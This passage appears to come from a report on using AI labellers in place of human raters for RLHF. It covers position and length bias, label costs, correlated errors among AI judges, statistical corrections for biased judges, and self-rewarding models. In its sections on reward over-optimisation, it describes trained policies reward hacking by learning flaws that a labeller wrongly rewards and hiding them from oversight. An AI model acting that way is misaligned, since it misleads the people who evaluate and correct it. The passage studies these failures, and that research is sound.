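Larger labellers are less affected by the order of the summaries. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the smallest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, the medium version in 21% and the large one in 18%. The direction of the bias also changed with size. When the large version chose the same position both times, it was the first one 94% of the time, while for the two smaller versions it was nearly always the second. If a developer always listed the new model's response first, the labels would be biased, and switching to a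 smaller labeller could reverse the bias.

Averaging the labeller's judgments over both orders removes most of the harm from position bias. Suppose the labeller gives whichever summary comes first a 70% chance of being better. Each summary then averages 50% across the two orders, so the reward model learns no preference from the pair rather than a false one. The labeller has to process every pair twice. With this correction, labels from even the smallest PaLM 2, which was no larger than the policy, trained a policy whose summaries evaluators preferred to the baseline's 68% of the time.

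### Where human labels did better

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a simulator that let researchers test training methods without paying people for labels. They wrote thirteen prompts for three OpenAI models and treated each as a separate annotator. The test instructions were everyday requests, such as for help with handwriting or a list of skills to put on LinkedIn. The simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a fourth crowdworker agreed with it 66% of the time, so on this measure the AI labels were about as good as one more person's.

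Crowdworkers disagree with one another and with themselves, so Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of the simulated labels at random to imitate them. When they ranked eleven systems using the simulated feedback and again using human feedback, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

They then tested whether people would like a model trained on AI labels. Human evaluators compared each model's responses with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. The starting model won 44% of these comparisons. Training on human labels raised its win rate to 55%, and training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, without the added noise, raised it to 50%. Training on the deliberately noisy labels did not improve the win rate, which was 43%.

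GPT-4's labels produced a little over half the gain that human labels did. With 805 test instructions, each win rate has a standard error of nearly two points. The five-point gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

This result differs from the tie that Lee and colleagues found, perhaps partly because of who the raters were. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues used the same small pool of crowdworkers for the human labels and the final evaluation, and had selected them for agreeing with the researchers' own judgements. The RLHF policy could therefore learn what those particular people liked. Lee and colleagues reused human labels from other projects, which were a weaker guide to their evaluators' tastes. A company that trains on its own users' choices is closer to the AlpacaFarm situation and has more to lose by switching to AI labels.

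AlpacaFarm also compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, but the $3,000 spent on 10,000 human labels would have bought 250,000 noise-free labels from the simulated annotators. Dubois and colleagues did not test whether more AI labels would have closed the gap. In his textbook, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy with little bias, and synthetic data as biased with little noise. If he is right, buying more AI labels would help less than their price suggests, because extra labels average out noise but not bias.

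The same experiments show the risk of using the same AI labeller to evaluate the policies trained on its labels. When people both labelled the training data and evaluated the policies, training improved the policies up to a point and then made them worse. When a single GPT-4 prompt did both, the decline never appeared, so a developer who relied on its evaluations would have trained for too long.

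AI labellers may also be unable to judge some material well. *MM-RLHF* (2025) relies on human labels for questions about images and video, despite their cost, arguing that models could not pick up fine visual detail or subtle differences between responses. That applied to the models of early 2025 and may not be true of newer ones.

Both the Google study and AlpacaFarm treat human choices as the standard. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) does so explicitly, defining bias as any difference between the AI's preferences and people's. Under that definition, an AI labeller can at best match people. That standard is reasonable for a chatbot meant to please its users, but less reasonable for judgements of harm if human raters are as inconsistent as Ghafouri and colleagues found.

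For summaries and ordinary conversation, AI labels are good enough that a developer could reasonably choose them because they are cheaper. But the AlpacaFarm gap is large enough to matter to a developer whose product competes on how much people like it.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues worked out their cost per label from public price lists in September 2023. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output, a token being a word or a piece of one. Their average prompt was 830 tokens long, the labeller's written reasoning took another 61, and each pair needed two passes to deal with position bias:

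2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) ≈ $0.057

They rounded this up to six cents. For human labels, they used the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so each human label would cost $0.67. The calculation is only a rough guide, because they used the price of GPT-4 although the labels in their experiment came from PaLM 2. They also left out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller.

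Other estimates show a wider price gap between human and AI labels. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives prices in yuan for comparing nine responses to the same prompt (36 pairs), and Lambert gives rough figures for 2026.

| Source | AI labels | Human labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $0.06 per pair | $0.67 per pair | 11 |
| Dubois and colleagues | $12 per 1,000 pairs | $300 per 1,000 pairs | 25 |
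| Lambert | under $0.01 per label | $1 or more per label | over 100 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥0.32–0.35 per prompt | about ¥150 per prompt | over 400 |

The ratios vary so much partly because the estimates cover different costs. The human price in *HRLAIF* covers three annotators for every pair. That price is uncertain, because the paper's own figure of ¥6.3 per pair would bring 36 pairs to ¥227, but the ratio is in the hundreds either way. Dubois and colleagues claim a fiftyfold saving as well as the twenty-fivefold one in the table. The larger saving is for noisy labels. To flip a quarter of the labels, the researchers replaced half of them with random choices, which cost nothing.

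Even at the smallest of these ratios, AI labelling saves enough to pay for extensive human checking. At the prices that Lee and colleagues used, a developer could have an AI label every pair, have people relabel nine pairs in every ten, and still spend slightly less than on human labels alone. Some of the saving can also pay for a better AI labeller. *HRLAIF* used a more elaborate labelling procedure for maths and multiple-choice questions, which improved the overall accuracy of the labels by 9.75% and added at most a few hundredths of a yuan to the cost of each prompt. AI labels are therefore much cheaper for the kind of labelling that crowdworkers can do. These estimates don't include the price of experts, who would make both the human labels and any checking of the AI labels more expensive.

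### Sending the hard pairs to people

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to pool them, but Lee and colleagues gained nothing from doing so. They trained a reward model on both kinds of labels for summaries, and the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not significant, and evaluators who compared the two policies directly had no clear preference. The researchers suggested that it might work better to train on AI labels first and human labels second, or to use far more AI labels than human ones.

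Dividing the pairs between people and AI looks more promising. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ask people to label only the pairs that the AI probably got wrong. To find these pairs, they label every pair with an off-the-shelf model and train a reward model on those labels. They then score the same pairs with the reward model and sort them by how far the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's.

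A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned across the dataset, and Xu and colleagues found that most such labels agree with people's. A gap near zero suggests that the reward model has no basis for choosing between the two responses. A strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts the general pattern, so the researchers reverse it. People label the doubtful pairs that come next in the ranking. The corrected labels and the AI labels that seem most likely to be right then train a new reward model, and the process repeats.

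On Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversation data, Xu and colleagues report matching the quality of a fully human-labelled dataset with only 6–7% of the human work. Policies trained on the resulting data did better than policies trained on all the human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the careful selection of pairs. If people label 7% of the pairs, the average cost per pair falls from 67 cents to about 11 at the prices Lee and colleagues used. At Lambert's prices it falls from a dollar to about 8 cents, nearly all of it for human work. Once AI labels are this cheap, reducing their price further saves very little, and the developer's main problem is deciding which pairs people should see.

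The method finds isolated mistakes more easily than repeated ones. If the labeller always favours the longer summary, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the mistaken labels end up looking among the safest. Xu and colleagues guard against this by showing people a sample of the safest-looking pairs at the start. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 50 pairs in a dataset of 50,000. It would expose a labeller that had misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a mistake that affects only one kind of prompt.

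The human raters also have to judge the pairs they receive correctly, because Xu and colleagues count a label as correct when it matches the human one. For the clinic's appointment program, the method might correctly flag the pair with the double-booking flaw as doubtful, then send it to a rater who picks the flawed version because it looks tidier.

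## Does a more consistent label mean a more correct one?

A labeller that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong, because consistency removes only random errors, such as those from misreading a line or clicking in a hurry. Averaging many labels also tends to cancel random errors, since they point in different directions, but it doesn't remove systematic errors, which recur in the same kind of case.

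If n raters score a response independently and the developer takes the average, statisticians split the expected error into two terms:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

The left side is the squared distance between the developer's figure and the correct one, averaged over many repetitions. Bias is how far the raters' average score is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely individual scores scatter around that average. Suppose the clinic's double-booking program deserves 4 out of 10, but its tidy code leads raters to give it 6 on average, with a variance of 4. With one rater, the mean squared error is 2² + 4 = 8. With ten raters it is 4.4, and with a hundred it is 4.04, but adding more raters can't bring it below the squared bias of 4.

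### A thousand comparisons

Majority voting can make a systematic error more frequent. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons, 900 have a better answer that any careful reader can identify, and each rater picks it 75% of the time. In the other 100, the more attractive answer has a hidden flaw, and each rater picks the sound answer only 40% of the time. The raters err independently, and the developer uses the majority's choice.

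| Raters per pair | Right on the 900 visible cases | Right on the 100 hidden cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 71.5% |
| 3 | 84% | 35% | 79.5% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 90.2% |

A majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below one half. Voting therefore makes the raters' more likely answer even more likely. A developer who looks only at the last column sees the labels improve by almost 19 points, while the labels on the hidden cases go from poor to almost always wrong.

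Suppose one AI labeller replaces the raters and always gives the same verdict on the same pair. It picks the better answer in every visible case and the attractive, flawed answer in every hidden one. It is right 90% of the time, about as often as the majority of 101 people, and needs to read each pair only once, so it is an excellent source of cheap labels. But it is wrong on all 100 hidden cases, where a single human rater would be wrong on about 60, and asking it again would not change its answers.

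Banerjee and colleagues measured high self-agreement in their AI labels, which shows that little random error remained. High self-agreement doesn't limit how biased the labels could be, because a different labeller could be just as consistent and wrong on half the visible cases too.

Agreement with a human rater would be misleading here too, as it was with the clinic's program. A rater agrees with this labeller 73.5% of the time, but would agree with a perfect one only 71.5% of the time. Human labels at least show signs of the problem, because 40 of the 100 hidden cases have a correct label that contradicts the others, and someone looking for disagreements might investigate those cases. The AI labeller's verdicts contain no such contradictions.

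### Mistakes that models share

Real AI labellers make systematic errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reviews earlier research which found that models prefer longer answers and answers containing lists regardless of quality, and that they rate their own answers above those of other models. A developer can cancel position bias by swapping the order of the responses. Swapping does not remove length bias, but length can be measured and adjusted for, as in the Google study of summaries. Nobody can adjust for a hidden timing flaw in this way until they know to look for it. Dorner and colleagues think it infeasible to list and correct every bias by hand.

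Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether using a different model as the judge is enough to remedy a model's preference for its own answers. They asked 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, and posed each question in two formats. The multiple-choice format showed each model's true accuracy and which mistakes it made. In the other format, the models answered in their own words, and nine judges marked those answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

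Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers needed a measure of similarity that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than that, and a positive value means they tend to make the same mistakes.

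All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because strong judges resemble other strong models, which earn higher marks. Controlling for the judged model's accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all of them remained statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

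These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. But shared false beliefs would produce these correlations, because a judge with no answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, and a wrong answer looks right if the judge holds the same wrong belief.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one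 from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

The comparison with random choice overstates how odd this agreement is. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two people who both miss a question would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Some shared "mistakes" may also be correct answers that the answer key marks wrong. For supervision, though, why the models agree matters less than the fact that a second model often misses the first one's mistakes.

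Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, replacing the answer key with its answers and scoring the other models against them. Models weaker than the judge scored too high because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. This effect was largest for models from the judge's own company. Models stronger than the judge lost marks when they correctly answered questions the judge got wrong.

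The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, but the trend among them gives no reason to expect better models to solve the problem. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that higher accuracy produces by itself.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* also found in 2024 that 37 models all missed the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions, often with far more agreement on one wrong option than would be expected by chance.

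*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models chose the same wrong option on some of those questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but voting could not identify which one. If their mistakes were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote.

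The formula at the start of this section assumes independent raters. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of c, averaging n raters reduces the variance only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging fifteen models reduces the variance slightly less than averaging two independent ones would. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all fifteen share.

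### How many expert labels a judge can save

A developer can correct an AI judge's bias without knowing its cause by comparing some of the judge's verdicts with correct ones. Suppose the judge passes 70% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts check 500 of those answers and pass 60%, while the judge passed 72% of the same 500. The judge's pass rate is about 12 points too high, so the developer corrects the overall 70% to 58%. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a family of statistical methods that combine a few reliable labels with many cheap ones.

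The size of the correction is hard to guess from how often the judge and the experts agree. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), AI judges agreed with experts 85% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that with 85% agreement, a model's score could still be 15 points too high or too low. If the judge scores one model too high and another too low, it could rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores are nearly 30 points apart.

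So the developer needs expert labels, and Dorner and colleagues asked how many of them a judge can save. They assume that both judge and experts mark each answer pass or fail, that the experts check a random sample, and that the final estimate has to be unbiased. The most that any method can then save depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the experts':

largest saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

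The main theorem also assumes that the judge's marks match the experts' at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are correct. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the saving factor is at most 2, however many answers the judge marks. A factor of 2 means that 500 expert labels plus unlimited judge labels are as useful as 1,000 expert labels alone.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge catches every wrong answer but also marks an equal number of correct answers as wrong. The judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, so the theorem applies. But half of the answers it marks as wrong are correct, and only the experts can determine that proportion. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the saving factor is 1.8, so the developer still needs about 560 expert labels where it would otherwise need 1,000.

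In practice the savings were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, and found factors above 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Having the judge output its confidence as a probability raised the factor, but it stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit rises when the judge is more accurate at judging answers than the model is at producing them. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the limit goes from 2 to 10. That can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialized judge. Choosing more selectively which answers the experts check can also help somewhat.

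The theorem is about evaluation, meaning the estimation of one model's average score. It does not imply that AI labels can replace at most half of the human labels used in training. Training doesn't require an unbiased average, and the summary experiments showed that a policy can improve a great deal on imperfect labels. The theorem does apply when the developer measures how good the trained policy is. If the policy is at least as capable as the judge, a tenfold or hundredfold saving on labels falls to at most a twofold saving on the expert labels needed for that measurement.

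### Correcting for known error rates

Another group of methods estimates the two ways in which a judge can be wrong and works backwards from them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, revive a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. For a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a raw pass rate of 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of 50%. The raw pass rate from this judge overstates a model's accuracy when that accuracy is below 75% and understates it when it is above 75%.

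To estimate q₀ and q₁, the developer needs people to supply correct verdicts. In their simulations, Lee, Zeng and colleagues used 200 human-labelled answers, and the error margins on the corrected estimates contained the true value about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat using the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, one judge was accurate enough.

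Reusing one set of human labels for several models would save money, but it assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw marks of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those marks with shared human labels increased the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, which wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma.

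The formula put the two models in the wrong order because Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's. The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is close to zero for a judge little better than guessing, so small errors in the estimated rates cause very large errors in the result. Labelling each model's answers separately and using a form of prediction-powered inference recovered the right order, but put Gemma about 14 points ahead. A Gemma judge made the same mistake as Mistral Large and marked down the model from its own family, so a developer can't assume that a particular judge will favour related models, though judges may do so on average.

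Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a more cautious method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They use a small human-labelled sample to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then estimate those rates, within their ranges, together with the model's failure rate. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. A version that treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

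Shen and colleagues also prove that if a developer fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values, the estimate stays biased even as more labels shrink its variance to zero. The formula at the start of this section shows the same pattern.

All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues explicitly assume that people can assess whether a response is right. If the human labels came from the raters in the invented example, the methods would accurately estimate how often those raters approve of answers, including the hundred flawed ones.

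### Why training enlarges a small error

A labeller bias of two points makes an evaluation score wrong by two points, but in training the policy changes in response to the score, so it learns to produce more of whatever the labeller wrongly rewards. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is meant to limit this reward hacking.

The reward formula given earlier allows a rough calculation of the effect. The policy that gets the highest average reward, after the penalty, gives each response a probability proportional to

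π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If one response scores higher than another, training multiplies the odds of writing it by exp(gap / β).

On the hidden cases, raters choose the flawed answer 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their labels exactly scores the flawed answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than the sound one. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model wrote the flawed answer in 1 of 20 attempts and the sound one in the other 19, the trained policy would write the flawed one in about 15 of 20.

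More consistent labels make this problem worse. The majority of 101 raters chooses the flawed answer 98% of the time, so its score leads by almost four points, which is enough for the trained policy to write it practically every time. A perfectly consistent AI labeller has the same effect. Random mistakes do much less harm, because they shrink the gap between two scores but don't reverse it unless they flip more than half the labels.

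Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, and a reward model may learn something from the visible cases that helps it with the hidden ones. A stronger penalty slows the damage, but it also slows improvement on the visible cases, which probably supply most of the early progress. Once the policy rarely makes visible mistakes, it has less to gain from fixing them, so more of any further increase in its score has to come from flaws that the labeller rewards.

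This pattern of rising scores and falling quality is called reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell. More labels helped, but the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the only errors came from the smaller models' imperfect learning. If the labeller is biased, a reward model trained on more labels learns that bias more accurately.

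This decline never appeared in AlpacaFarm when GPT-4 judged responses in both training and testing, perhaps because it rewarded the same faults in both. Correcting GPT-4's judgments with human labels would help only if developers collected new labels as the policy changed. Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between two models, and a policy late in training is in effect a different model from the one it started as. They therefore need correct judgments of the policy's latest responses from someone who can recognize the flaws it has learned to hide.

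## What happens when the labeller is no stronger than the model it trains?

A model can improve by training on labels from an equally capable model, or even on its own labels. But it mostly learns to give good answers more often to questions it could already sometimes get right, and the gains tend to stop after two or three rounds. This matters for the oversight claim because the systems that most need supervising will be at least as capable as whatever supervises them. Most of the experiments that made AI feedback popular instead used a strong model to label for a weak one.

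### Strong labellers, weak policies

The Google study's main comparison of AI and human labels used the large version of PaLM 2 as the labeller and the extra-small version as the policy. Lee and colleagues remark that training a reward model on AI labels can be seen as distillation, training one model to reproduce what another has learned. Developers of open models did much the same in 2023 and 2024, with GPT-4 as the labeller. The 2023 paper on one of these models, Zephyr, has "direct distillation" in its title.

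Distillation can make a small model much better, but it is weak evidence about oversight because the judge was already more capable than the model being trained.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether labels were the best way to transfer the stronger model's knowledge. They took about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a public dataset whose answers came from GPT-3.5, and used them to train several open models, including Llama and Mistral, in two ways.

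The usual method first trained the model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions. For each remaining instruction, GPT-4 chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from the new model, and the researchers trained the model on these choices with DPO. In the alternative, GPT-4 wrote an answer to every instruction and the model learned to imitate those answers, without preference labels. GPT-4 then judged the finished models' answers to 805 test instructions against those of an older OpenAI model. The researchers also ran versions with Claude in GPT-4's place.

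Sharma and colleagues found that adding GPT-4's labels to training on GPT-3.5's example answers could raise a model's win rate by more than ten points. But training on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every open model they tried. When GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. They concluded that the gains credited to AI feedback came almost entirely from using a labeller stronger than the model that wrote the examples.

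They illustrate one possible reason with a simulation that has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers, and another trains on 500,000 pairs of its own answers, labelled according to the true ranking. The imitator ends up better because the other student's pairs contain hardly any excellent answers.

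The choice of open model also mattered more than the source of the pairs. Mistral 7B reached a 71.1% win rate when trained on pairs that included its own answers, and 68.5% on pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% on pairs with its own answers and 47.6% on pairs with Mistral's.

The study used GPT-4 to judge the results, which may have exaggerated the advantage of imitation. AI judges tend to rate their own answers higher, and a model that imitates GPT-4 writes like it. Human evaluators might have found a smaller advantage, or none. Sharma and colleagues expected the judge to favour the models trained on GPT-4's labels instead, because the labeller and the judge had the same preferences.

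Sharma and colleagues call their claim limited and warn against extending it to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, while a model may need more computing power to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to read both. The Google study fits the point about people. Its human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the dataset's human-written ones 79% of the time, so imitating the human-written summaries more closely would not have produced as good a policy.

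The critique also offers no alternative for the case that matters to oversight, because a developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to imitate. The study removes much of the evidence that AI feedback adds something beyond distillation, but it doesn't show whether labels from an equally capable model would help.

### Labels from an equal

Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries by replacing the large labeller with the extra-small PaLM 2, the same size as the policy. The resulting policy beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large labeller, and the difference was not significant.

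This is surprising, because the small labeller agreed with human raters on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one. However, much of the small labeller's error came from position bias, and averaging its judgements over both orders of each pair removed most of the effect.

The two models in this test differed in their training. The labeller had been trained to follow instructions in general, while the policy had been trained further on Reddit summaries. For helpful conversation, Lee and colleagues used exactly the same model in both roles. It scored its own responses directly during training, and people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

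No stronger model provided the feedback in that experiment, so distillation from the labeller cannot explain the result. The result also counts against reading Sharma and colleagues broadly, as showing that AI feedback only makes up for weak example answers. Their simulation is compatible with the result, though, because they expected labels to help when the policy's own samples already include very good answers. But the experiment tested helpful conversation, which people can judge, so Lee and colleagues could measure the improvement by asking them.

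### Training on its own scores

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated the process, using each improved model as the next labeller. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three scores out of five, which the researchers averaged. They paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on those pairs. They did this twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942.

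| Measure | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of an answer | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
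| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, and the model became a slightly better judge without being given more examples of judging. But its answers also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may account for some of the improvement. To check GPT-4's verdicts, they judged answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same trend.

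The model got slightly worse on the bottom three rows, which use questions with known answers. On a different set of questions, GPT-4's marks for the model's mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 10. Higher marks from an AI judge therefore didn't guarantee more correct answers, although the difference in questions means this doesn't prove that GPT-4 was rewarding worse reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their training prompts had little to do with the skills these benchmarks measure. They also conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

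The training also relied on other models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared versions of the model to decide when each round should stop. Most of the improvement in judging came from human rankings, which the researchers used to filter the scoring examples. Training on those examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added three more points. In the second round, however, the share of answers with perfect scores that people also ranked highest fell from 44.3% to 43.2%.

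Later work has tried to improve the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues in which the model also evaluates its own judgements. The 2025 paper notes that the existing methods did poorly on mathematics, and in its own method the model judges individual steps of a solution instead of the whole answer.

### Why checking can improve answering

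It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from itself. The explanation is that a model can sometimes recognize a right answer more reliably than it can produce one, much as a person can check a completed crossword more easily than fill in an empty one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the labeller selects − accuracy of all the answers

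Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right, and the labeller passes 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It passes 24 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so 46% of the passed answers are right, a gap of 16 points over the model's original 30%. If the model learns to reproduce the selected answers faithfully, its accuracy rises to 46%. A labeller that passed right and wrong answers equally often would leave the model's accuracy at 30%, however many answers it labelled.

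This labeller is often wrong, yet it raises the model's accuracy by half. The result of the next round depends on which wrong answers the labeller passes. The table gives the model's accuracy with three labellers, which all initially pass 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| Rounds of training | Labeller A: passes every kind of wrong answer equally often | Labeller B: cannot tell half of the wrong answers from right ones | Labeller C: prefers some wrong answers to right ones |
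|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 63% | 46% | 41% |
| 3 | 77% | 46% | 35% |

Labeller A doubles the odds of a right answer in every round. Labeller B rejects 35 of the original 70 wrong answers but can't tell the other 35 from right ones, so it passes 80% of both. After one round, the only mistakes left are the convincing ones, and further rounds don't improve the model. Labeller C rejects 42 wrong answers and always passes the other 28, which is more often than it passes right ones. The first round removes the obvious mistakes, but every later round makes the model worse.

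All three labellers would get the same score on a test using the starting model's answers, and the models they train would be equally accurate after one round. A developer would have to measure real accuracy again after the second round to tell the labellers apart.

Even labeller A can only choose among answers the model has written. If the model is right 30% of the time on every question, there are right answers to select for every question. If it is always right on three questions in ten and never right on the other seven, its average is still 30%, but no labeller can find a right answer to those seven.

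### Where models gain nothing

Song and colleagues measured the gap on tasks with known answers. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from almost any method of checking, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did gain, and with a suitable method of checking, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so if the trend has continued, current ones should gain more.

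On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. The largest model reported, Qwen-2 72B, answered 41% correctly, and filtering its own answers changed that by less than one percentage point. A model that lacks the fact a question asks for, such as who won a battle, is usually no better at checking an answer than at producing one.

A particular labeller may be unable to check a task reliably even when the task is easy to check in principle. In sudoku, a player can check a finished grid far more easily than solve an empty one. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 72B raised its solve rate from 9% to 26% by selecting among its own attempts, while the 7B version stayed at 2%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had not learned to check a grid reliably, even though the rules are simple.

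They also repeated the training over several rounds on school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The trained model solved more problems than before when allowed a few attempts at each, but fewer when allowed many. Training had made its common right answers more common, but some rare right answers had disappeared, perhaps because the model couldn't recognize them.

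After one round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than the selected answers they had trained on. Some of this apparent self-improvement came from learning to put answers in the format the test required, rather than from getting better at mathematics.

In the experiments most important for oversight, one model wrote the answers and another judged them. With the other model held fixed, a more capable judge widened the gap and a more capable writer narrowed it. Song and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the stronger writer's mistakes being harder to detect. A weak labeller supervising a strong policy has both disadvantages, and they warn that it may produce no gain. Weak-to-strong training, described in a later section, relies on what the stronger model already knows instead of on the supervisor's ability to find its mistakes.

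### Sharpening

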